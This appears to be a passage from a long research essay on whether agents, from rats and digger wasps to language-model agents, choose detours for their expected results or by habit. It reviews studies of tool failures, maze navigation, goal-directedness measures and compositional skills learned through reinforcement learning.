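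Blue was the wrong choice. Only the first picture paid in the last phase, so green was still worth 2 cents and blue 1. A planner who understood this would have stayed with green. In another version, Gershman and colleagues explained in the instructions that the later screens no longer mattered, and counting again made no difference. Replay had apparently given the students a stored preference that reflected consequences, but not those of the choice they were now making.

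The evidence for replay is suggestive but not strong. The effect of counting in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance, and people could also have used the three quiet minutes to deliberate. Gershman and colleagues say that other versions of the competing theories could probably reproduce their results.

Replay makes it harder to tell from the moment of choice whether an agent has replanned. An agent that uses replay looks up a stored value when it chooses, just as a habitual agent does, but it may have computed that value a minute earlier by working through the consequences. If it did so after the block, and the new value made it change course, it changed course because of an expected outcome, which is adaptive replanning.

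### Parts that both kinds of control share

Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, think it is a mistake to treat model-free and model-based control as the two basic components of choice, because each is made of smaller parts, some of which they share. Both need a way to assign value to an outcome such as a slice of apple, which may depend on how hungry the animal is, and a rule for when to take the best-looking option and when to explore. Model-based control also has to learn what leads to what, and that learning might use prediction errors like those that drive model-free learning.

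A treatment that reduces model-based control could have affected any of its parts, so the reduction alone doesn't show which one. For example, when people in Kool and colleagues' game had to hold two numbers in mind, they may have lost the ability to search ahead, or only the memory of where each choice led.

Each kind of control can also look like the other. A planner that makes a mistake in its search can fail a devaluation test, and a model-free learner with a good memory can pass one if it treats what it remembers and what it sees as a single situation. Collins and Cockburn add that habit and model-free control may not be the same. People who do well on tests of goal-directed action tend to score higher on model-based control, but researchers have struggled to find a matching link between habits and model-free control.

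They also describe a planner that searches part of the way and then relies on stored values for the rest. This is the most literal way for flexibility to come in degrees, because the search can be one, two or ten steps deep. Once the rat has relearned what the halls are worth, looking one step ahead from the start is enough for it to go right. With an extra corridor between each door and its hall, the rat would need to look two steps ahead unless it had also relearned what the corridors were worth. Russek and colleagues let their simple model-free agent look one step ahead, and it still couldn't find a new reward at the far end of the maze.

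Collins and Cockburn conclude that learning varies along many dimensions, including how people use working memory, how they divide the world into situations, and whether they learn during or between tasks. This is probably true but hard to test, because researchers can explain any result by adding another dimension. The two-way split at least made predictions that experiments could contradict, and that is how researchers found where it fails.

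### The wasp that repeats itself

The rigid end of the range is less clear-cut than its best-known example suggests. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, and checks inside before dragging it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and checks inside again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

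*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the story of the *Sphex* wasp back to its source. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Both took the story from a 1963 book on the brain by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book of 1931, credits the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre. The same paragraph also describes a result that Wooldridge left out, in which the Peckhams repeated the test with an American *Sphex* and the wasp dragged the cricket straight in after a number of trials.

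Fabre's own results were mixed too. He reported the forty repetitions in 1879, and the other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. In a second colony, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three trials, and her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in a third place, the wasps went back in to look every time. Later studies of digger wasps also gave mixed results. Keijzer concludes that endless repetition is not the normal outcome, and adds that wasps sometimes have practical reasons to go back in and look.

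None of this shows that the wasps plan, since a wasp that stops inspecting after three trials may just have become less responsive to a cricket at the entrance. But Fabre played the same trick on wasps of one species, and some gave up the routine almost at once while one repeated it forty times. Persistence apparently varies by degrees even within a species, and two repetitions are too few to tell how persistent a wasp is. They are also too few to judge agent A, which might stop retrying on the fourth attempt.

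### Whether a mixture of two kinds is still two kinds

Defenders of the division into two kinds can accept most of this. A person who sometimes plans and sometimes acts from habit has two kinds of control, however often they use each. This reply applies to much of the evidence for a continuum. Momennejad and colleagues' best model is a weighted sum of the outputs of two methods, which remain distinct at a weight of 0.5. Russek and colleagues even say that the behavioural difference between model-free and model-based methods on these tests is "categorical, and not a question of degree".

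The reply works against a weighted mixture but not against the successor representation, which is a single method. An agent with a successor table passes one of the habit theorists' tests and would be expected to fail others. It stops pressing the lever when the food is spoiled, because the reward for food has dropped to zero, but it doesn't adjust at once when a link changes some way down the route. By the two criteria, it wants the result, but its belief about what causes the result can be out of date in a way that a planner's would not be.

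Replay is a problem for the reply too. The rat that rests between choices stores values as habits, but those values come from working through consequences. There is no separate occasion on which the rat plans instead of acting from habit. Whether its choice reflects the consequences depends on the number of replays, which can be zero or more.

The lesion studies, which point to separate brain regions for habits and goal-directed actions, are harder to reconcile with this view. Russek and colleagues suggest that both regions might run the same learning rule on different inputs. One region would receive the animal's current location, and the other would receive the future visits it expects from there. Damage to either region would then have the effects found in the experiments. They also point out that dopamine, a chemical signal that many researchers think carries the prediction error in model-free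 learning, seems to affect model-based choices too. Their suggestion fits the evidence, but two separate systems that influence each other might fit it as well.

There seem to be more than two separate mechanisms, then, and some produce results between habit and planning. Asking whether behavior is habitual or planned is reasonable at those two extremes, but it doesn't suit a rat with a successor table.

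### One line or several

If flexibility came in degrees on a single scale, we could rank agents by flexibility. The table below shows which changes each method can handle after the agent has encountered the change but before it has retraced the whole route. The last column is for an agent that learns of a changed reward only when it is about to choose.

| How the agent chooses | Changed rewards | Changed links | Must also choose differently further on | Changed reward, no time to rest |
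|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values only | no | no | no | no |
| Successor table learned from experience | yes | no | no | yes |
| Successor table rebuilt from single links | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Stored values with replay | yes, after enough replay | yes, after enough replay | yes, after enough replay | no |
| Full search | yes | yes | yes | yes, if it can finish the search |

Without the row for replay, the methods could be ranked in order, each working in every case where the one above it works. Replay has no fixed place in that ranking, because the replaying agent beats both successor tables when it has time to rest but does worse than either when it doesn't. Which of them is more flexible depends on whether the surroundings change faster than the agent can catch up.

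Recombination doesn't fit on the line either. Suppose agent E has the same routines as agent C and chooses among them with a successor table learned on earlier jobs. When the user writes that the script no longer needs the library, E stops because a usable library is no longer worth anything, but C builds it anyway.

When the server goes down, though, C does better. E has often obtained a usable library by running the install command but never by searching the disk, because it searched only while hunting bugs. Its table therefore favours installing, and E repeats the command much as A does until the predicted value of installing has fallen a long way. C searches the disk at once, finds the folder and builds.

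E is flexible about its goals and rigid about its methods, while C is the reverse, so neither is simply closer to planning. Agents can differ in at least two ways: how many new combinations they can produce when a route closes, and how much the expected result determines which one they use. A long record of successful detours is evidence mainly about the first.

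## Whether language-model agents choose a detour for its result

Counting the detours an agent finds is easier than telling whether it chose them for their results. Language-model agents add a difficulty because they write out reasoning before most actions, often as if comparing options, and so look like agent D. But agent C would also look like D if its programmer made it print "building from source seems best" before every build. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produces the action.

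An agent's behavior under the right conditions is better evidence. The two-box test gave pigeons a familiar cue for pushing a box that they couldn't stand on. To repeat this with a software agent, an experimenter must present a routine's usual cue when the routine won't serve the goal. The agent must also have enough information to work this out, because without it D does no better than C. Most recent experiments on language-model agents lack one of these conditions.

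### Tools that fail halfway

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks. In each task a user asks for something, such as the price of a share in euros, and the agent has to get it through a chain of calls to simulated tools. During the run, the test software makes a tool return either an error message or a wrong answer that looks normal, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either fault can affect the first call only or every call.

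When no tool failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 77 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 71 per cent. The table shows how often they finished when a tool failed. In the "warned" rows, the prompt told the model to expect failing tools and outlined ways to recover.

| Model and prompt | Error, first call only | Error, every call | Wrong answer, first call only | Wrong answer, every call |
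|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 27% | 5.75% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.75% | 25.25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.75% | 30% | 6.75% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.25% | 42.5% | 43.25% | 34% |

These drops are large, but recovering from a fault doesn't always take replanning. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents dealt properly with a fault, whether or not they finished the task. With the warning, the nine models dealt with about 81 per cent of the errors that cleared after one call, but only 38 per cent of the lasting ones. An error that clears after one call needs only a stereotyped retry, so agent A would have dealt with all of them.

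In ToolMaze, a temporary error and a lasting one can begin with the same message. This is the only case there in which the cue stays the same while the route that works changes. But the agent can't tell the two errors apart until it tries again, so it might as well repeat the call once and, if that fails, try something else. B's list could include that rule.

Tasks with spare tools don't separate C from D either. Several tools can do the same job, and the test software applies the fault to whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working. An agent that tries any tool resembling the failed one will therefore succeed, as a pigeon would if both boxes had flat tops. Upreti and colleagues' score for switching after an error has the same weakness.

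The effect of the warning also has two possible explanations. Sonnet may have been able to work out a detour all along but not suspected a fault, or it may have followed the outline in the prompt as B follows its list.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that replanning is a separate ability that doesn't come with general improvement. Among six models with publicly released weights, a tenfold increase in size went with a 17.85-point gain in success on tasks without faults but only a 4.88-point gain in recovery from faults. They could be right, but six models are few for fitting such a trend. Their recovery score also mixes different abilities, since it counts retrying, switching to another tool, and stopping when a task has become impossible.

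### Tools that only look right

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a harder problem in *PlanBench-XL*. Its 327 shopping tasks draw on 1,665 tools, too many for an agent to see at once. The agent has to search for tools by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls.

To block a route, the test software replaces a tool the agent needs with a substitute that returns an error, returns a wrong value without warning (such as a refund status of "tuna"), or does a related but different job (such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund). At least one route to the answer always stays open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of the tasks when no route was blocked, around 30 per cent when only one route was left, and 11.36 per cent when that route was the longest.

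The order-status tool is a bit like the box with prongs, in that it resembles what the agent needs but won't do the job. For each of the four models studied closely, such tools made up at most 3 per cent of the substitutes it called, and GPT-5.4 never called one. This suggests that the models take account of what a tool does, at least when choosing the next call. But the tool's name and description state the difference, so an agent could avoid it just by matching words.

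The other two kinds of substitute have the opposite problem. They look like the right tool until the agent calls them, so even D would call them the first time. The drop in performance when only the longest route was left is also hard to interpret. The request stays the same while the working route changes, but an agent that plans only a few steps ahead would also do worse on a long route.

The models' behaviour after calling a substitute is more revealing. They never passed an error message on to another tool as if it were data, but they passed on the silently wrong values 42 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 56 per cent of the time. An agent might do this because having a value of the right type is its cue for the next call, or because it believes the value. Any agent that checks its steps should be suspicious of "tuna", but not every wrong value is so obvious.

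The best sign that the models chose by result is the direction in which they searched. Models that more often searched backwards, from the information they wanted to the tools that would produce it, also solved more tasks (correlation 0.80). Two weak models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, made about 17 and 14 forward searches, from the information they had, for every backward one. C also works forwards, from whatever is on the screen, while STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. Still, stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways, and we can't tell from ten models which difference matters.

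Failed runs contain signs that agents do not choose a detour for its result. In 78 per cent of the unhelpful calls without blocking, the model had already found a tool that would have helped. About 74 per cent of the unhelpful calls used tools from recent searches, which resembles C building whatever folder appears on the screen. But an agent usually searches for a tool in order to use it, so D would also call recently found tools most of the time. A fair comparison would need the share of helpful calls that used tools from recent searches.

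Lack of persistence doesn't seem to explain the failures. When no routes were blocked, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77 per cent of its failures, although its instructions said that every task had a solution. But when Liu and colleagues told models to keep exploring each time they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, most models' accuracy with routes blocked rose by less than five points.

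### A key with no door

An agent in a maze is easier to study because the researcher knows where every move leads. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The model saw the whole maze as a grid of text symbols and chose one step at a time. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floor to corridors with no loops.

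In open mazes, all of the model's moves lay on a shortest route to the goal, compared with two thirds in the densest mazes. This shows that walls make the task harder, but not how the model picks its moves. Adding walls would hurt a model that headed straight for the goal until it met a wall, and also one that planned a route but lost track of it.

Arghal and colleagues also rotated and mirrored the mazes, and in another test they swapped the start and the goal, which reversed the route but left the walls in place. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model wasn't relying on fixed responses to particular layouts. But it had not practised the original mazes, so it had no old route to unlearn. The goal was also visible, so the model could have headed for it wherever it was, like the mice that swam towards a platform they could see.

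Arghal and colleagues produced a better test by adding objects to the maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door and left the key. The key still looked like something to collect, but it was useless for reaching the goal and the model could see that there was no door, so this setup is the closest match to the two-box test among these studies.

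The model mostly passed, reaching the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs and leaving the key alone in 83 per cent. But three quarters of its wrong moves led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal it was given.

So the model seems to have been drawn somewhat to the key itself, though the goal determined most of what it did. The evidence is limited because the mistake did little harm. Collecting a useless key takes a few extra steps, and the model can still reach the goal afterwards, whereas a pigeon that pushes the wrong box under the banana gets nothing. Fewer than 3 per cent of the moves were wrong, so the three-quarters figure also rests on a small number of moves.

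In another version, the maze had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. This preference is not an error, because a planner has no reason to avoid the key. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of these runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching mazes without a key. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the key, but a gap of about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

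### Acting on a wrong map

An agent can be drawn to a useless key even when it sees that there is no door. An agent with a wrong map has a different problem. If D misread a version number and thought an outdated source folder was current, it would build the folder for the result it expected. Its log would look like C's, but its mistake would be a false belief rather than a faulty way of choosing.

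Arghal and colleagues examined how the model represented its surroundings using probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe predicted whether the model represented it as wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. The resulting map was right for about 70 per cent of squares. It showed roughly where the model and the goal were, but was poor on walls.

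On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were among the best moves on the decoded map. In those cases, the model may have chosen sensibly but been mistaken about its surroundings. This is a good reason not to judge an agent only by its success, and not to count every wrong turn as a habit.

The figure probably overstates how many errors came from wrong beliefs. In an open maze, more than one move is often right, so a wrong move will sometimes suit the decoded map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded map, which is odd if the model acted on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded map better than the real maze, but allowing more positions also makes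 more moves count as right.

The share was lowest, at 37.4 per cent, in the densest mazes. These mazes have the most detours, and detours depend on walls, which the probes decode poorly, so the method is least informative about the moves that matter most here. Arghal and colleagues could also predict some of the model's next few moves from its internal activity, which is weak evidence that it looks ahead.

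Okcu and colleagues studied the reverse error, in which the model has the right information but still acts badly. They ran the same model 200 times in one small maze with a key and a locked door. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then tried to go that way. They also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. Its preference changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its six reports about its present situation was correct. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct.

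These results make it unlikely that wrong beliefs about the present situation explain most of the model's changes of mind. They don't show that cues drove the bad moves, because a model can correctly represent where it is, which way is blocked and whether it has the key, and still miscalculate where a route leads ten steps later. It would then be choosing the route for its expected result, but predicting that result incorrectly.

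Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct. If the model had given its favourite move a probability below 0.7, it always switched. At 0.95 or above, it still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases, while a neutral sentence changed its preference in fewer than 10 per cent. An added sentence can therefore redirect the model without any change in where the moves lead. The model seems to be responding to a cue, although a planner would also have some reason to trust a conclusion in its own reasoning.

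Sometimes the test itself creates the wrong belief. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes such a flaw in ToolMaze. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record, so the model later had reason to think that all the calls had run. An agent that skips a step for this reason hasn't failed to replan. The researchers who found the flaw fixed it for their own experiments and repeated the affected runs, but it is unclear how much the flaw lowered the scores that Zhu and colleagues reported.

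### Whether agents use the abilities they have

A model can also miss a good detour because it doesn't use abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for a given goal. In research on animal learning, the term describes actions chosen by weighing their results rather than by habit, a distinction Everitt and colleagues' measure doesn't make.

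Their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R_{\pi}] - E[R_{0}]}{E[R_{\text{best}}] - E[R_{0}]}$$

Here $E[R_{\pi}]$ is the agent's average score on a task, $E[R_{0}]$ is the average score from acting at random, and $E[R_{\text{best}}]$ is the score the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. A value of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by a random amount. To estimate $E[R_{\text{best}}]$, Everitt and colleagues first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks it thought tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers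 17.5 and the model's 16.5, the model's goal-directedness would be $(16.5 - 15)/(17.5 - 15) = 0.6$.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, close to 1. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its tower-building but didn't close the gap.

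A model's score doesn't show whether it acted on cues or weighed results. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may score low because it is serving one of those. A model could also score high without weighing results, by following a learned routine of measuring everything several times and then stacking the tallest blocks. The tower task never includes a case where measuring looks right but is useless. A version that gave the exact heights and still offered the measuring command would come closer to the two-box test.

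They also tested persistence more directly: a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Agent A would do very well on this test. Everitt and colleagues see a similar problem in counting a model's measurements, because the model can get stuck repeating the same output, and the count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

Newer models can measure either too little or too much, whereas the models in 2025 measured too little, although no later study repeats the same test. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy, simulated laboratory readings and asked them to find the best candidate. Three spent most of the readings re-testing candidates they had already tried, while another trusted single readings too readily on one of the simulated data sets. The models that re-tested too much were short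 of new candidates worth trying, and they re-tested less when they had a list of untried ones. Their re-testing therefore seems to come more from a small repertoire than from a lack of effort.

Agents have also become better at searching partly hidden surroundings, but unevenly. Arghal and colleagues let their model see the whole maze partly because language models, including the leading ones, did badly in partly hidden mazes and kept going back over the same ground. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), agents search a picture while seeing only part of it at a time. Claude Fable 5 searched most of the picture and rarely returned to the same place. GPT-5.6 Terra returned to places it had already seen on 46.1 per cent of its moves in one setting. Giving the agents a map of where they had been often helped, so some of the aimless wandering in earlier tests was probably caused by poor memory rather than a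 habit of going back.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple scripted strategies beat language models on a range of search tasks. In one task, the models often found a good spot early and spent their remaining tries close to it. The detailed examples come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models.

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (April 2026) presents a way to separate errors in exploring from errors in using what an agent has already found, based only on the agent's actions. Agents move around a partly hidden grid and must discover which parts of a task depend on which. Across the models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for about 95 per cent of the differences in success, while errors in using what they had found accounted for less than 1 per cent. Small changes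 to the software around the model reduced both kinds of error.

So these agents seem to lose most when they have to find things out. But because the method measures only actions, it can't show why an agent explores. An agent drawn to any square it hasn't seen may take the same path, and get the same score, as one looking for a missing fact. The researchers can adjust the grid to require more exploration, but that also changes the cues the agent sees.

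### A fallback that looks right but won't serve

The useless key comes closest to a test that would settle whether language-model agents choose a detour for its result, but it takes the agent too little effort and doesn't replace anything the agent needs. The package server can provide a harder case.

Suppose a coding agent has done twenty jobs in which the server was down. Each time, the error message included a library's name, the library's source folder was on the disk, and building from that folder solved the problem. The old package file in the download cache was no use on its own. Building from source is now the agent's familiar fallback.

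In the twenty-first job, the user wants to study a crash that someone reported in March, so the agent has to reproduce it. The server is down, and the error message, the folder and the cached file are the same as before. The agent reads in the project's notes at the start that a change in April fixed the crash, that the source folder dates from May, and that the cached file dates from February. If the agent builds from the folder, the build will succeed and the library will work, but the crash will be gone. The agent should install the cached file instead.

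A would repeat the install command, while B and C would end up building. D would install the old file, because only that route leads to a crash. The screen shows no warning against building comparable to the message that the script no longer needs the library. The agent has to combine the three dates, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats had to combine the barrier with their knowledge of where the medium path led.

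The experimenter should run this job and an ordinary one a hundred times each and count only the agent's first detour, since a later change of course may just be a reaction to a useless build. If the agent builds first in 95 of the ordinary runs and 90 of the crash runs, its choice depends almost entirely on the familiar cue. If it builds first in 95 of the ordinary runs but only 5 of the crash runs, its choice depends almost entirely on the expected result.

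A result in between, such as 95 and 50, would need further testing. The experimenter could stop a copy of the agent just before it chooses and ask it for the three dates, and ask another copy whether a build would crash. An agent that gets the dates wrong has a wrong map. One that knows the dates but wrongly expects a crash hasn't put them together. One that answers both questions correctly and builds anyway isn't acting on what it knows. The experimenter must question copies because a question could prompt the agent to do reasoning it would otherwise have skipped.

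Two other checks would help. The first is to make the old file the familiar fallback in half of the runs, with building as the right answer, so that a general preference for quick installs isn't mistaken for foresight. The second is to vary the number of practice jobs. If cues drive the choice, the agent should pick the useless fallback more often after twenty practice jobs than after none. If the agent chooses by results, practice should matter much less.

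A language model could still pass without comparing what the routes would produce, because its training text probably includes plenty of advice to reproduce a bug in the version where someone found it. To prevent this, the experimenter can invent the reason for preferring one route. For example, the notes might say that the user's label printer accepts files only from copies of the library made before April. Advice in the training text wouldn't cover this invented rule, so the agent would have to work out from the notes what each route would produce. The experimenter would need many such rules, because an agent that picks between two routes at random is right half the time.

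## Whether trained models reach beyond the combinations they have learned

An agent that chooses detours based on their results can choose only from the detours it can produce. For a language model, those depend on training. Training might add new kinds of reasoning step, or it might only make the model better at using steps it could already take. In the second case, even the model's most flexible reasoning would recombine those steps.

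### Old steps and a rule for when to use them

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers have two main ways to turn it into a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and gets a reward for right answers. In distillation, it learns to imitate reasoning that another model wrote.

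Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models out of their base models. They used a small network to sort a reasoning model's sentences, based on the model's internal activity, into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking an intermediate result, setting a subgoal or dropping one approach for another. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activity, which is a fixed pattern of changes that makes the base model take that kind of step.

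The hybrid runs both models side by side, but only the base model writes the text. When the two models would write different next words, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activity to identify which kind of step is due and adds the matching direction to the base model before it writes the next word. Otherwise, the hybrid doesn't intervene.

The base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems, and a reasoning model trained from it by reinforcement learning solved 93.4 per cent. The hybrid solved 90.7 per cent, closing about 88 per cent of the gap. Across four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and three sets of maths problems, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average, although they changed the base model's activity at only about 5 to 12 per cent of words. With four distilled models, the hybrids closed 11 per cent of the gap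 on average.

Recovery depended on which direction was added and when. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, adding the direction for a randomly chosen kind of step cut recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Adding directions at random places made the smaller model worse than its base and cut the larger one's recovery to 28 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation changes the steps themselves.

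This is good evidence of recombination within reasoning. The routines are types of reasoning step, and training mainly changes their order. It is like improving agent C by changing when its search and build routines run, without changing the routines themselves.

But the hybrid doesn't show how a reasoning model picks the next step. It might react to a cue, as C does, or work out where the step would lead, as D does. The reasoning model runs alongside the base model and makes this choice with its full abilities, so any look-ahead it has would reach the base model too. Venhoff and colleagues call the rule for choosing steps a heuristic, but they copied it without examining how it works.

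Recovery was also lower on harder problems. For the two largest reinforcement-learning models, the hybrids closed between 49 and 60 per cent of the gap on the two harder sets. Training may have taught these models some new steps, or a handful of fixed directions may be too crude to bring out every step the base models already had. The same two explanations could account for the low figure for distilled models. An earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), reported that adding or subtracting a direction made distilled models backtrack more or less often. So a distilled model's steps are also units that an experimenter can switch on, even if its base model lacks some of them.

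### Using a step more often and using it well

If training teaches a model when to use its steps, the steps it uses more often after training should help. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur et al., 2026) tested this on 15 small models, some reasoning models and some ordinary models from the same families. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours appeared in each of 15,282 answers to text and image problems. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated how much more often answers with it were right than answers without it.

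| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Difference in accuracy when present (text problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% of answers | 3–15% | +12.4 points |
| Testing alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning | about the same | about the same | +79.6 |

Reasoning models used the first three behaviours much more often, but these behaviours were weakly or negatively associated with correct answers. Well-matched confidence was the strongest sign of a correct answer, but it was no more common in reasoning models.

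The figure for confidence is probably inflated. GPT-4o saw the correct answer while marking, and a judge who knows an answer is wrong will tend to call confident reasoning overconfident. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that GPT-4o rarely marked confidence as well matched in lucky guesses, but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

The figures for the other three behaviours could be low because models express doubt and try alternatives mainly on hard problems. To check this, Nyandwi and colleagues had a small model answer each of 250 maths problems eight times and compared answers to the same problem. In the model's reasoning version, answers in which it corrected itself were right more often than those in which it didn't, by 27 percentage points. In the ordinary version, the difference was 8 points. Answers in which the reasoning version tested alternatives were right more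 often by about 5 points, and those in which it expressed uncertainty were right about as often as those in which it didn't.

This fits what Venhoff and colleagues found. Both versions can correct themselves, and the reasoning version seems to do it at better moments. But the comparison doesn't prove that the corrections caused the right answers, since a model that is close to the solution may also find it easier to notice a mistake.

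The result most like a detour is how often models reached the right answer after at least one mistake marked by GPT-4o. Reasoning models did so 40.8 per cent of the time on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 17.8 per cent for ordinary models. On a set of logic puzzles, the rates were 11.1 per cent for reasoning models and 24.5 per cent for ordinary ones. A general ability to replan should have helped on both sets, whereas a habit of rechecking calculations would help with the maths but do little for the puzzles.

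### Learning to combine

These studies use steps that a model could already perform in sequence. Epstein's pigeons did something harder when they combined skills they had learned separately.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a language model can learn to combine skills it already has. They taught a model functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the output of another. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles every letter, applying *f* and then *g* turns "abc" into "ccbbaa". The model learned to nest pairs of functions that it had never practised together, and to nest more than two. The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model had already learned that task's basic skills. Neither result appeared when they instead trained the model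 on the same data to predict the next word.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *OMEGA*. Their mathematics tests separate combining known methods from finding new ones. To test combination, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two skills separately, then set problems that needed both. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. To test for new methods, they trained the model on problems that a familiar method solves, then set similar-looking ones where that method fails or becomes unmanageable.

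Reinforcement learning greatly improved each skill separately, but the improvement seldom carried over to problems that needed both skills. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In one setting, the model did unusually well on such problems before training but lost that advantage after training on the familiar method. In Luchins's water jar experiments, practising one method had much the same effect on people.

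The two studies may disagree because they trained their models differently. Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for nesting functions, while Sun and colleagues rewarded theirs only for using each skill alone. Sun and colleagues also tested harder combinations. A nested function runs one skill after the other, but they chose problems that no simple sequence of the two skills would solve.

Later experiments suggest that models need practice at combining skills as well as the skills themselves. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports tests on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended the model's ability to chains of three to five parts if the model had first studied worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had every skill the chains required.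 The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, and nobody seems to have resolved the tension.

In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for the smallest of four models and from 58 to 78 per cent for the largest. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

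Combining routines therefore looks like a skill that a model has to learn, and can then extend to longer combinations. Epstein's pigeons needed no practice at combining, but their surroundings linked the routines for them, because pushing the box produced the sight that set off climbing. A model solving a problem in text has to use its own last result as the next input.

In most of these experiments, the problem specifies which skills to combine, so the model doesn't have to choose a combination based on the result it would produce. The number game Countdown does require this choice. The player gets some numbers and a target and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. With 2, 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 56, (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) works.

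In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on this game by reinforcement learning. The models then solved problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and wrote expressions of new shapes. They learned balanced expressions like the one above before lopsided ones, and stayed weak on those that nest to the right, such as 9 − (2 × (5 − 3)). This weakness remained among expressions of equal depth, so depth can't explain it. A program that tried every combination and checked the total would have no trouble with any particular shape. The models apparently choose combinations by their results, but from a range in which training has favoured some shapes over others.

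### Planning problems with the names changed

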